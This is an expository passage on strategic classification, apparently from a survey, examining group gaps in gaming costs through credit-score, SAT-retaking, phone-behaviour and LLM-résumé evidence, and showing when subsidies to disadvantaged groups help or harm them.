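More recent evidence shows the same pattern. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people with no delinquency in the next four years, Black people scored 71 points lower on average than white people. Among those with no late payment at all between 1997 and 2020, the difference was about 13 points. Qualified Black borrowers would therefore still have to raise their scores more, on average, than qualified white borrowers to reach a common cut-off.

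Bakker and colleagues also found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people became delinquent within four years, compared with 47% of white people. This gap counts against applying Hu and colleagues' assumption that τ_B ≤ τ_A to these scores. If the same score predicts less repayment in B, a lender that wants a given chance of repayment would need a higher true threshold for B. The gap doesn't affect the burden, which covers only people who repay.

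Milli and colleagues had no data on what it costs to raise a credit score, so to calculate burdens they assumed a linear cost of α per point and tried several values. With the same α for both groups, the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers grew as the lender raised its threshold, and it grew faster when α was larger. When they instead assumed that each point cost Black borrowers κ times as much as white borrowers, the gap again grew with the threshold, and faster for larger κ. They plotted the gap for each assumed cost but did not estimate which assumption was closest to the truth.

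The study assumes the costs rather than measuring them, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in practice, and it doesn't test whether unequal costs exist. It finds empirically that the two score distributions differ in the way Theorem 4.1 requires. With that difference and a linear cost, the formula for the gap guarantees that the curves rise.

A cost that is linear in the Federal Reserve's published scores is generally not linear in FICO points, because the published scores are ranks. A rise of 5 points moves a person past 5% of the population. Near the middle of the distribution, where people are close together, this may take only a small change in the underlying score. Milli and colleagues put the usual prime-rate cut-off at 58 out of 100, which looks like a simple rescaling of FICO's 620, since 620 is 58% of the way from 300 to 850, rather than a conversion to a percentile.

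The reason given for expecting κ above 1 is also only suggestive. People can improve their scores by paying off debt, which is easier with higher earnings, and Black workers earn less on average than white workers. But someone who earns more and owes less has probably become a safer borrower, so the wage gap is better evidence of unequal costs of improvement than of unequal costs of manipulation.

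### Burden or utility

An alternative to burden is the average payoff of qualified candidates, which Milli and colleagues call social utility. An accepted candidate receives 1 minus what she spent, and one who gives up receives 0. Social utility is therefore 1 minus the burden, except that nobody's cost counts for more than 1:

utility(σ) = 1 − E[min(cost of acceptance, 1) | qualified]

The cap makes sense if the aim is to measure how much worse off people are, because a candidate who stays out loses only the place, whether reaching the cut-off would have cost her 1.1 or 5. The uncapped burden is almost five times as large in the second case.

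Theorem 3.1 also holds for utility, so qualified candidates' payoffs fall as the learner moves from the non-strategic optimum to the Stackelberg optimum. Under the conditions of the two theorems, group A's utility is still never lower than group B's, but the difference need not grow with the threshold. In the running example, it grows at first and then stops growing.

| Cut-off | Utility in A | Utility in B | Utility gap | Burden gap |
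|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.844 | 0.792 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.708 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.653 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| 0.80 | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.069 | 0.133 |

At a cut-off of 0.65, every qualified applicant finds it worth the effort to get in, so the two gaps are equal. At 0.70, some qualified members of B have given up. Raising the cut-off further can't reduce their payoffs, but it keeps reducing the payoffs of members of A who still make that effort.

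The utility gap can even shrink as the cut-off rises. If qualified applicants in both groups were more common near 0.4 and steadily rarer towards 1, the gap would fall from 0.109 at a cut-off of 0.70 to 0.107 at 0.733. It would shrink only because A's qualified members had lost more than B's, many of whom had already stopped trying to reach the cut-off.

Milli and colleagues prefer burden to utility because utility depends on how people actually behave, and they doubt that everyone responds optimally, as the utility formula assumes. An applicant who doesn't realise that a course would get her in might not take it, even though it would cost her only 0.3. Her utility is then 0 instead of the 0.7 that the formula gives, while her contribution to the burden is 0.3 either way. Burden therefore measures how demanding the rule is, but it can't show how many people the rule keeps out. *Ambiguous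 Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies learners that announce a range of possible rules instead of a single one, still uses burden to measure the harm to users.

Both measures leave out unqualified candidates. Milli and colleagues point out that a loan can harm someone who goes on to default, so making it easier for her to get one may not help her. Leaving out unqualified candidates is therefore reasonable for lending, but it also omits what they spend to be accepted. At a cut-off of 0.65, the university wrongly accepts 250 unqualified members of A, who each spend between 0.75 and 1 to raise their scores.

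## Evidence that gaming costs differ between groups

The results so far depend on the cost condition that gaming never costs group B less than group A. The credit-score study also assumed its costs. A direct test would measure what the same rise in score costs people in each group, but most of the evidence concerns how many people manipulate or how much they gain by it.

### Take-up, cost and effect

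Take-up is the share of a group that manipulates. In the running example, with a cut-off of 0.70, a third of A and a quarter of B raise their scores. This difference comes entirely from costs, but take-up can also differ when costs are equal. Suppose raising a score costs 3 per unit in both groups, and original scores have density 2x in A and 2(1 − x) in B. Then 36% of A and 31% of B would raise their scores, because a larger share of A starts within reach of the cut-off. Groups with unequal costs can also have equal take-up. In the earlier example with gaming and improvement, both groups gamed equally often although gaming cost B three times as much.

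The same effort can also raise one group's scores more than another's. Suppose an hour of preparation costs everyone 0.3 but raises scores by 0.1 in A and only 0.075 in B, perhaps because A has better tutors. Each unit of score then costs 3 in A and 4 in B, as in the running example. Evidence about how preparation affects scores therefore bears on the cost condition, but only together with evidence about what preparation costs each group.

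### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured manipulation costs directly in a field experiment in Nairobi, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025; earlier version *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and used an app to record over 1,000 indicators of how each person used their phone. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to help decide how much to lend. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time, and some borrowers had already learned to game the lenders' rules.

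In some weeks, the researchers paid participants a fixed amount whatever they did, which let them observe participants' normal behaviour. In other weeks, they paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

The researchers assume that changing a behaviour by d costs ½ × c × d², so each extra call or text is more trouble than the last. Someone who earns β per unit chooses d to maximise

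β × d − ½ × c × d²

which gives d = β/c. The researchers know β because they set it, and they observe d, so they can work out c.

The estimate of c is 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so paying one cent per text would lead to about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per call would lead to about two extra calls. The estimates for single behaviours are imprecise, but a joint test gives strong evidence that people responded to the payments. Their responses grew roughly in proportion to the rate of pay, as the assumed cost function implies, although they responded less to penalties than to rewards.

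How easy manipulation was also varied between people. Those who rated their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. This self-rating explained more of the variation than any other personal characteristic the researchers tried, but much of the rest was unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th, or 2.5 times as easy in the 2020 version of the paper.

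In the university example, someone who will accept a cost of at most 1 can climb √(2/c), so a 9% cost advantage lets them climb only 4% further. If members of B could climb 0.25, members of A could climb 0.261, and the university would make 32 errors instead of 250. If the groups' costs differed by a factor of two, members of A could climb 0.354 and the university would make 311 errors. But the twofold difference is between individuals rather than groups, and if both groups have the same mix of people who find gaming easy and hard, it causes errors without favouring either group.

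Even the 9% figure is uncertain. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues repeated the estimation many times using only one randomly chosen week of paid behaviour per person. These estimates varied widely and on average had the opposite sign, implying that people with advanced skills found manipulation harder. Such small samples are bound to be noisy, so this doesn't refute the main estimate, but it suggests the experiment was barely large enough to detect a difference of this size.

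The experiment estimates no difference in cost by income or race, and it isn't obvious whether poorer people would have higher or lower costs. A participant who badly needs money will do more for a given payment, so this method will assign her a lower cost. This is correct for Hu and colleagues' model, where costs are relative to the value of acceptance. Björkegren and colleagues also suggest that people whose time has fewer other uses may have lower costs. The poorer group could therefore have the lower cost where manipulation takes time rather than money.

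### Decision rules that anticipate gaming

The researchers then used their cost estimates to design rules that predict personal characteristics, such as income or intelligence, from phone use. They compared these with ordinary rules fitted by LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors. Unlike the LASSO rules, which are fitted to normal behaviour, the new rules use the weights that should work best after people have responded to them.

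For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer texts. The new rule deducted 0.107 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send. The reward for outgoing calls, which are harder to change, fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

In the final stage, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. Some saw the formula, and others were told only what the app predicted. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over several characteristics.

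| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Switching to the new rule when disclosing the formula would limit the increase to 9%. With the formula shown, the new rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, it was 5% lower, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to game, so most of the error did not come from manipulation.

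The cost estimates predicted gaming of the ordinary rule less accurately. They implied an error of $7.78 once people saw the formula, but the actual error was $4.64. For the new rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. People may find it harder to respond to a formula with several parts than to an offer of a few cents per text. The estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction 75.4% of the time when participants saw the formula, compared with 38.5% when they saw only the target.

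When the model left out unexplained differences between people, it predicted the errors of the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody gamed. This supports Frankel and Kartik's argument that a learner can't subtract the effect of gaming when it varies between people.

People's predictions were a poor substitute for the experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff of the research centre, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Their answers implied that making a call was 1.4 times as costly as sending a text, but in the experiment it was 14 times as costly. If informed people misjudge the costs of different behaviours this badly, their intuitions about which group has lower costs also deserve little weight.

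### Retaking the SAT

The best evidence for admissions tests comes from retake rates. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, found that only half of SAT takers retake the exam, and that the share is lower among students from low-income families and students from underrepresented minorities.

Goodman and colleagues used students' preference for round numbers to study the effect of retaking the test. A student who scores 1,190 is more likely to try again than one who scores 1,200, although the two are almost equally able. If students just below a multiple of 100 end up with better results than those just above it, the extra retaking is the likely reason. Simply comparing students who retake the test with those who don't would be misleading, because those who retake it may be more ambitious.

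A 2018 draft by Goodman and colleagues estimated that one retake raised scores by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. Retaking also made students more likely to enrol at a four-year college, especially low-income and underrepresented minority students. The published paper estimates that equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the income gap in four-year enrolment and up to 7% of the racial gap, down from 20% and 10% in the draft.

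The groups that gained most from retaking the test were therefore the least likely to do it. This is hard to explain if everyone faces the same costs and knows the benefits. In slides for a 2019 talk, Goodman and colleagues listed financial, time and psychological costs among the barriers that entrance exams create, along with mistaken beliefs about the exam's importance or the student's own ability. A student who wrongly thinks that a second attempt won't help may not make one even if her costs are low. The lower take-up is consistent with the cost condition, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to costs rather than false beliefs. The estimated gains apply to students who retook the test because they had just missed a round number, and others might gain less.

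Whether retaking counts as manipulation depends on why scores rise. A student may learn more mathematics before the second test, become more familiar with the format, or have a luckier day. If colleges count the better of two scores, luck alone could produce much of the gain. For example, if a tenth of the variance in scores were luck, the better of two attempts would average 0.18 standard deviations higher than a single attempt, which is more than half the gain in the 2018 draft. Enrolment figures can't show whether retaking is manipulation, because a student can enrol without being ready for the course.

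Retake rates are also weak evidence about paid preparation. A retake is the same for everyone, but tutoring varies greatly in price and quality, so the gap between rich and poor could be much larger for tutoring. To find out whether tutoring adds skill or only raises scores, researchers would need to assign it at random and follow the students through college. If it only raises scores, tutored students should do worse in college than untutored students with the same scores. The Brazilian natural experiment, in which higher stakes made scores more informative, is some evidence that preparation can add skill. To the extent that it does, unequal access to preparation causes unequal qualification rather than errors by the learner.

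### Job applications written with language models

Language models let job applicants manipulate their résumés at almost no cost. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) study two groups of applicants who ask a model to rewrite their résumés. The paper assumes that prompting costs nothing and that the groups are equally qualified and have the same distribution of original résumés, so they differ only in the quality of the model they can use.

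In their theory, a language model leaves an applicant's experience and skills unchanged but replaces features of style, such as vocabulary and grammar, with random draws. A better model makes high draws more likely. Each applicant submits the original or the rewritten version, whichever would score higher. The employer can't tell who used which model and sets one threshold that accepts as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones.

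The better model gives every member of A at least as high a chance of acceptance as a member of B with the same original résumé. Suppose both résumés are just below the threshold, and rewriting gets the member of A over it with probability a = 0.6 and the member of B with probability b = 0.2. The gap in their chances is 0.4.

Manipulation costs are unusual here because an applicant can raise her score somewhat for free but can't raise it further with the same tool at any cost. Cohen and colleagues found that rewriting a résumé a second time with the same model changed it little, so a member of B can't make up for a weaker model by using it more often.

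Their proposed remedy is that the employer should rewrite every submitted résumé with its own model and count the better of the two versions, which gives each applicant two "tickets". If the employer's rewriting succeeds with probability h, an applicant fails only if both attempts fail. The gap becomes

[1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)] − [1 − (1 − b)(1 − h)] = (a − b)(1 − h)

With h = 0.5, the member of A gets in with probability 0.8 and the member of B with probability 0.6, so the gap is halved.

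The proof requires that the employer can keep the same threshold, which it can do if its model is no better than A's. Unqualified members of A could already submit résumés rewritten by a model at least as good, so the threshold already excludes any résumé that the employer's model might produce for an unqualified applicant. With a better model, the employer might make unqualified applicants' résumés good enough to pass and have to raise the threshold.

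Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers in the technology sector, counting an applicant as qualified if her occupation matched the job. They randomly assigned the résumés to the groups and scored them with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job description. Members of group A always had GPT-4o, then a premium OpenAI model, and the employer used it too. The table shows the share of qualified applicants whom the employer accepted and the gap between the groups, in percentage points.

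| Job | Model available to B | Accepted, one ticket | Gap | Accepted, two tickets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 10 | 14% | 5 |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 9 | 11% | 8 |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 4 | 13% | 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% | 27 | 38% | 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 15 | 30% | 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 0 | 36% | 1 |

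The second ticket helped most when members of B had no model. It made little difference to the gap when they had GPT-4o-mini, which was nearly as useful as GPT-4o for this purpose. The employer rejected most qualified applicants in every case because it was trying to avoid false positives. For the project manager job, when members of B had no model and there was one ticket, it accepted about 16% of qualified members of A and 6% of those in B.

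The researchers assigned the models themselves, so the experiment shows how much unequal tools can affect a simple scoring program's results, but it doesn't show that real groups have unequal tools. The results may also differ when employers screen with language models. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave such models pairs of résumés in which one applicant was clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 96% of the time, but many models did worse. When two applicants were equally qualified, the models often chose one instead of declining to choose, so something irrelevant to the job must have influenced them. They may also favour text they wrote themselves. An applicant's advantage could then depend on whether she uses the same model as the employer, as well as on how good her model is.

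Cohen and colleagues also propose repeating the employer's rewriting many times. If the attempts are independent, the gap after n attempts is (a − b)(1 − h)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny. But the gap closes because everyone with any chance of passing eventually passes, so an unqualified applicant with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance after 100 attempts. The attempts may also be far from independent, since a second rewriting tends to resemble the first, and the gap would then close more slowly than the formula implies.

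### Whether cheap tools narrow the difference

In these experiments, better free tools narrowed the gap. For designers, the gap with one ticket was 27 points when B had no model, 15 when B had GPT-3.5, and zero when B had GPT-4o-mini, which replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's free model. Cohen and colleagues warn that the gap could widen again if companies reserve much better models for paying customers.

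Applicants also have to use the tools. Cohen and colleagues cite a January 2025 survey by the design-software company Canva in which 57% of respondents said they had used AI to create a résumé. We can't tell from that overall figure whether use differs by income or race, and even a difference in use wouldn't establish a difference in cost.

In theory, the outcome depends on how a tool changes the two groups' costs. In the university example, costs of 3x and 4x lead to at least 250 errors.

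| Effect of the new tool | Longest climb in A | Longest climb in B | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts both groups' costs by a quarter | 0.444 | 0.333 | 333 |
| Gives everyone 0.1 for nothing | 0.433 | 0.350 | 250 |
| Lets everyone raise scores at a cost of 2x | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

A tool that reduces everyone's gaming costs by the same proportion increases the number of errors, because it adds more to A's score gains than to B's. A tool that raises everyone's score by 0.1 for free has no effect, because the university can raise its cut-off by the same amount. Only a tool that gives both groups the same costs removes the errors.

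Even then, qualified applicants may be worse off. In the last case, the university has to publish a cut-off of 0.9 to classify everyone correctly. The social burden is then 0.417 in both groups, higher than it was for either group at any cut-off from 0.65 to 0.733. If the cost of gaming falls further, the university may not be able to screen it out at all.

### Which quantities researchers have measured

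Researchers have measured test retake rates by income and race, how retaking affects scores and enrolment, and how several language models affect résumé scores. Björkegren and colleagues measured the costs of manipulating dozens of phone behaviours and showed that these costs vary between people. Bakker and colleagues measured how the credit scores of people who repay differ between racial groups.

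None of these studies measures the cost functions c_A and c_B for groups defined by income or race. Even a reliable average cost for each group wouldn't be enough, because the cost condition, the number of errors and the learner's choice of cut-off all depend on how costs vary along the scale. The true thresholds are also uncertain, because measuring them requires knowing how people in each group with the same unmanipulated score later perform.

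The phone experiment suggests how to fill part of this gap. Researchers could recruit people from both groups with a range of starting scores, offer them randomly chosen payments for higher scores on a practice test, and compare how much each group improves. They would also need a second test that participants had no reason to game, to check whether the improvement came from learning. Because the payments would be in cash, the experiment would not show how much each group values a university place, which the model's costs also depend on.

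## Subsidising the higher-cost group

If unequal costs cause the learner's errors, the learner may benefit from paying some of group B's costs. Hu and colleagues study a learner that does this only to classify people more accurately. It can identify members of B when it pays the subsidy, but it must apply the same cut-off to everyone. They consider only monetary subsidies, although many barriers are not financial and are harder to subsidise.

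### A proportional subsidy

Under a proportional subsidy, a member of B pays a fraction β of her manipulation cost and the learner pays the rest. She will raise her score from x to σ if

β × [c_B(σ) − c_B(x)] ≤ 1

The largest total cost she will take on therefore rises from 1 to 1/β, and her group's effective threshold falls to

ℓ_B(σ, β) = c_B⁻¹(c_B(σ) − 1/β)

The learner now chooses σ and β together. To its penalty for errors it adds the cost of the scheme:

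λ × p_B × (1 − β) × ∫ [c_B(σ) − c_B(x)] f_B(x) dx, from x = ℓ_B(σ, β) to x = σ

The integral covers only the members of B who manipulate, since nobody else uses the subsidy. The constant λ sets how heavily spending weighs against errors. (The published formula leaves out p_B, but the results in the paper's main example require it.)

In the running example, where costs are 3x for A and 4x for B and the true threshold is 0.4, a β of 3/4 brings B's costs down to A's. A cut-off of 0.733 then classifies everyone correctly. With 3,000 applicants in each group, 1,000 members of B raise their scores to reach the cut-off, and the university pays an average of 0.167 for each of them, where 1 is the value of a place to an applicant. If λ is 0.75, this spending counts as much as 125 errors, so the university's total penalty falls from 250 to 125. The university would close the whole gap in costs if λ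 were at most 1.2, and would pay no subsidy if λ were 2 or more.

### Cheaper manipulation and a stricter cut-off

Hu and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that the learner's best choice can be a subsidy that makes some candidates in each group worse off and none better off.

The subsidy makes any given cut-off cheaper for B to reach, but it also weakens the learner's reason for keeping the cut-off low. Without the subsidy, raising the cut-off to exclude unqualified members of A would also shut out qualified members of B. Because the subsidy lets more of those members of B reach a higher cut-off, the learner can raise the cut-off. Anyone in B who started between the old cut-off and the new one is then worse off unless the learner covers the whole cost, because she used to get in for nothing and now has to pay something.

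Which effect is larger depends on the cut-off the learner would have published without the subsidy. In the running example, the university is indifferent among cut-offs between 0.65 and 0.733, so it could have published any of them. The table gives the average payoff in each group, counting 0 for people who stay out.

| Cut-off without a subsidy | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
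| 0.65 | 0.517 | 0.433 | 0.475 | 0.433 |
| 0.692 | 0.475 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 0.733 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.392 | 0.433 |

If the university started with a threshold of 0.65, nobody gains. It had already accepted every qualified member of B, so the subsidy brings B no new places. A member of B with an original score of 0.5 used to spend 0.6 to get in and now spends 0.7, even though the subsidy covers a quarter of her cost. In A, 250 people lose their places, and those who still raise their scores have to raise them by more.

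If the cut-off was 0.733 before the subsidy, it stays there. The 250 qualified members of B whom the university had rejected now get in, the others pay a quarter less, and nothing changes for A. If the cut-off was 0.692, members of B who started below 0.567 gain, those who started between 0.567 and 0.733 lose, and the average stays the same.

### An example in which the subsidy harms both groups

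Hu and colleagues prove the theorem using an example with curved costs, c_A(x) = 8√x + x and c_B(x) = 12√x. The true thresholds are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Original scores are spread evenly, the groups are equally large, each error carries a penalty of 1, and λ is 0.75.

Without a subsidy, the learner can classify B correctly by publishing

σ_B = ((12√0.3 + 1)/12)² = 0.398

At a cut-off of 0.398, the learner wrongly accepts members of A from 0.272 to 0.4, an error length of 0.128. Its main alternative is σ_A = 0.546, where it would make no errors in A but would wrongly reject members of B from 0.3 to 0.430, an error length of 0.130. It therefore publishes 0.398, which has the smaller error by about 0.002.

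When it can offer a subsidy, the learner's best choice is to publish 0.546 and set β at 0.558. The largest total cost that a member of B will take on is now 1/0.558 = 1.79, and her group's effective threshold is

ℓ_B = (√0.546 − 1.79/12)² = 0.348

The learner makes no errors in A and wrongly rejects members of B between 0.3 and 0.348, so the error length falls from 0.128 to 0.048. The subsidy, weighted by λ, adds 0.057, which brings the total penalty to 0.105. With 3,000 candidates in each group, the learner makes 144 errors instead of 383, and its spending on the subsidy counts as much as another 170 errors.

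The table shows what happens to four members of B.

| Original score | Cost to her without the subsidy | Cost to her with the subsidy | Paid by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.78 | Stays out (would be 1.16) | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four candidates are qualified and got in before the subsidy. With the subsidy, the candidate at 0.32 loses her place. The candidate at 0.35 keeps hers, but it costs her twice as much and is barely worth having, even though the learner pays 44% of the cost. The total cost almost quadruples, from 0.47 to 1.77, because the cut-off is much higher.

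Only the learner gains from the subsidy. Group A doesn't receive it but faces the same higher cut-off. Its unqualified members who started between 0.272 and 0.4 are no longer accepted. A qualified member who started at 0.45 previously had no manipulation cost and now has a cost of 0.64.

### Which learners' subsidies do harm

Theorem 2 proves that subsidies can harm the group that receives them, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Hu and colleagues use further examples to argue that such harm is not rare. Their model supports a more definite answer when there is a single score and both group-optimal thresholds are on the scale.

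Suppose that the learner would publish σ_B without a subsidy. A member of B who is only just qualified then spends exactly 1 to get in. A learner that subsidises B will not set the cut-off so low that unqualified members of B can reach it, because it could then pay a smaller subsidy and make fewer errors. The candidate who is only just qualified must therefore still spend at least 1, or stay out. For a candidate who starts higher, at x, and has to manipulate, the cost of reaching the cut-off is

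without the subsidy: 1 − [c_B(x) − c_B(τ_B)]

with the subsidy: at least 1 − β × [c_B(x) − c_B(τ_B)]

The second cost is higher for everyone who starts above τ_B, because the discount also reduces the advantage of starting higher. Members of A face a higher cut-off and receive no subsidy to offset it. So if the learner starts from σ_B, a subsidy it finds optimal can't make anybody better off.

The opposite holds if the learner would publish σ_A. The learner has no reason to raise the cut-off above σ_A, because that would reject qualified members of A, and it could accept at least as many qualified members of B at σ_A with a smaller subsidy or none. The cut-off therefore stays the same or falls while B's costs fall, and nobody is worse off.

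Small changes to the example can turn the harmful case into the harmless one. If A made up 50.5% of the candidates instead of 50%, the learner would publish 0.546 even without a subsidy. The same β of 0.558 would then shrink the range of false negatives in B from 0.3–0.430 to 0.3–0.348 without harming A.

As earlier sections explain, σ_A is a more likely starting point when most candidates are in A, when costs rise more steeply at the top of the scale, and, for lenders, when false positives carry heavy penalties. The subsidy does harm when the learner was already trying not to reject qualified members of B, because B is the majority or because the learner puts a high penalty on false negatives.

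For one such learner, a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive (2/3 against 1/3) and τ_B is 0.3. Hu and colleagues report that this learner would offer a tiny subsidy, with β at 0.994, that makes both groups worse off. Under their stated objective, however, it would offer no subsidy when λ is 0.75. Their general point still holds if spending has less weight. With λ at 0.5, the learner would set β at 0.857 and raise the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.592, leaving both groups worse off.

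### A flat subsidy

A flat subsidy covers the first α of each member's cost, so she pays

max{0, c_B(σ) − c_B(x) − α}

In the running example, an α of 1/3 would let members of B climb as far as members of A, but it would cost the university 75% more than the proportional subsidy with the same effect. People just below the cut-off pay nothing, and everyone else receives the full 1/3.

For flat subsidies, Hu and colleagues claim only that both groups can be worse off on average, although some individuals may gain. With a single score, however, nobody can gain when both groups are worse off on average. The scheme affects members of B only through c_B(σ) − α, so if that number rises, none of them is better off, and if it falls, none is worse off. Likewise, it affects members of A only through the cut-off, so it cannot help some of them and hurt others.

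A flat subsidy is also better for B. Suppose the learner starts at σ_B and raises the cut-off only as far as it can without rejecting qualified members of B. This adds exactly α to each B member's cost, which the subsidy then offsets. In the running example, the university would raise its cut-off from 0.65 to 0.733, every member of B would bear the same net cost as before, and only A would be worse off.

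### A world without manipulation

Subsidies do not eliminate spending on manipulation, which produces nothing of value in this model. If nobody is able to manipulate, the learner can be better off while both groups also get higher average payoffs (Proposition 5).

Hu and colleagues illustrate it with their example in which τ_B is 0.3 and the learner publishes a cut-off of 0.64. They compare this with one of 0.35 on original scores when nobody can manipulate.

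| | Average payoff in A | Average payoff in B | Learner's penalty (error length plus weighted spending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation, cut-off 0.35 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
| Manipulation, cut-off 0.64 | 0.527 | 0.485 | 0.183 |
| Manipulation and subsidy, cut-off 0.733 | 0.433 | 0.483 | 0.119 |

The last row uses a β of 0.577, which minimises the learner's penalty when λ is 0.75 and eliminates the learner's errors. The paper's appendix gives 0.806, which doesn't minimise the penalty as defined, but the proposition holds with either value. With the subsidy, the qualified members of B who started between 0.3 and 0.39 gain places, but the group's average payoff falls slightly because so many others incur higher costs.

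Group A gets more places when people can manipulate their scores. With 3,000 candidates in each group, 2,080 of its members get in at a cut-off of 0.64, compared with 1,950 if nobody can manipulate. But the total cost to them of raising their scores equals the value of 500 places. The members who get in only because manipulation is possible start with scores between 0.307 and 0.35, and after subtracting the cost of reaching the cut-off, each gains at most 0.13 of the value of a place.

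The ranking of the first two rows doesn't depend on the choice of 0.64, because both groups and the learner do worse than in the first row at every cut-off from 0.55 to 0.733. The ranking does depend on A's manipulation cost being fairly high. Suppose A's cost were only 0.5 per unit of score and the true threshold were 0.4 for everyone. No cut-off on the scale could then keep any member of A out. The university would publish 0.65 to get its decisions on B right, and A would do better than if nobody could manipulate, with an average payoff of 0.894 instead of 0.6.

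### Keeping the cut-off fixed

Hu and colleagues say that a conscientious learner can avoid their paradox by classifying people the same way after introducing the subsidy. This works only if "the same way" means keeping the published cut-off unchanged. A learner that kept accepting the same members of B would have to raise the cut-off, and a proportional subsidy would then leave those members paying more than before.

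With the cut-off fixed, a subsidy can only help B and does not affect A. But a learner that starts at σ_B gains nothing from the subsidy. If the university in the running example kept its cut-off at 0.65 and set β at 3/4, members of B could get in with original scores as low as 0.317. The university would make 250 new errors by accepting unqualified members of B, on top of the 250 it already made in A, and would also have to pay for the subsidy. It was willing to pay only because the subsidy let it raise the cut-off. A promise to keep the cut-off fixed would therefore need something to enforce it, or a learner that cares about more than errors.

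An outside body could fund the subsidy instead. In *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents*, Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues (2023) study a school that wants the most skilled students but sees only a test score, which equals skill multiplied by effort. Some students have less time for the test because of jobs or childcare. An outside body, such as a city scholarship programme, frees up the same amount of time for every student, regardless of how they use it. The school can choose how much time is freed up, within a range, and can also admit each student with a probability that depends on their score.

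Beyhaghi and colleagues show that this kind of subsidy can only help the school. Under the best admission rule, skilled students who miss guaranteed admission have run out of time, so they put the extra hours into the test. Less skilled students mostly stop with time to spare because more effort isn't worth it to them, so extra hours rarely change what they do.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, in which the learner also gains. The school's objective counts only the skill of the students it admits, not the effort they spend. The school's model also requires some effort to reveal skill, since nobody scores anything without it, whereas in the model of Hu and colleagues, scores are most informative when nobody manipulates.

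### Subsidising qualification instead

A learner or a government could also spend the money on making people better qualified. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with paying for SAT preparation. In its model, each person invests in becoming qualified if the better chance of acceptance is worth more to her than the cost, as in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. The learner then updates its rule to suit the new population. The same features can indicate qualification differently in the two groups, so a rule that is perfect for A may be poor at recognising qualified members of B. Few members of B then find it worthwhile to invest, and the learner has little reason to change its rule.

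For example, suppose that acceptance is worth 0.8, the groups are equally large, and the learner gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one. Each group has its own perfect rule. Being qualified raises a person's chance of acceptance by 1 under their own group's rule, but by only 0.5 under the other group's. The cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 2.5 in B. In the only stable outcome with any investment, the learner uses A's rule, and 80% of A but only 16% of B become qualified.

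If a subsidy reduces the highest cost in B to 1.6 and the learner keeps using A's rule, 25% of B become qualified. The subsidy also creates a second stable outcome, in which the learner uses B's rule and 50% of B but only 40% of A become qualified. The subsidy raises qualification in B in either outcome, but may lower it in A.

Liu and colleagues also simulated this with the credit-score distributions of four racial groups and assumed investment costs. Lowering the average cost for Black borrowers generally raised their qualification rate, but large subsidies reduced investment in other groups. When the learner used a separate rule for each group and the average cost for Black borrowers fell below 0.35, their qualification rate dropped again because the rule and the investment rate began to cycle.

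*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learner's rule fixed, so a subsidy can't lead to a stricter rule. The learner can tell rejected people which real changes would get them accepted, such as paying off debt. People may share this advice, and others may use it to fake the same changes. A subsidy that covers part of the cost of real improvement, and none of the cost of faking, leads more people to choose improvement.

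Even this subsidy can widen a gap between groups. Chen and colleagues simulated it on data about law students, incomes and credit, with randomly drawn costs. Large subsidies greatly reduced the gap between groups in how many people improved, but small ones sometimes widened it. This happened because only people whose costs were already low, mostly in the advantaged group, could use the small subsidies.

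## Fairness constraints and separate thresholds

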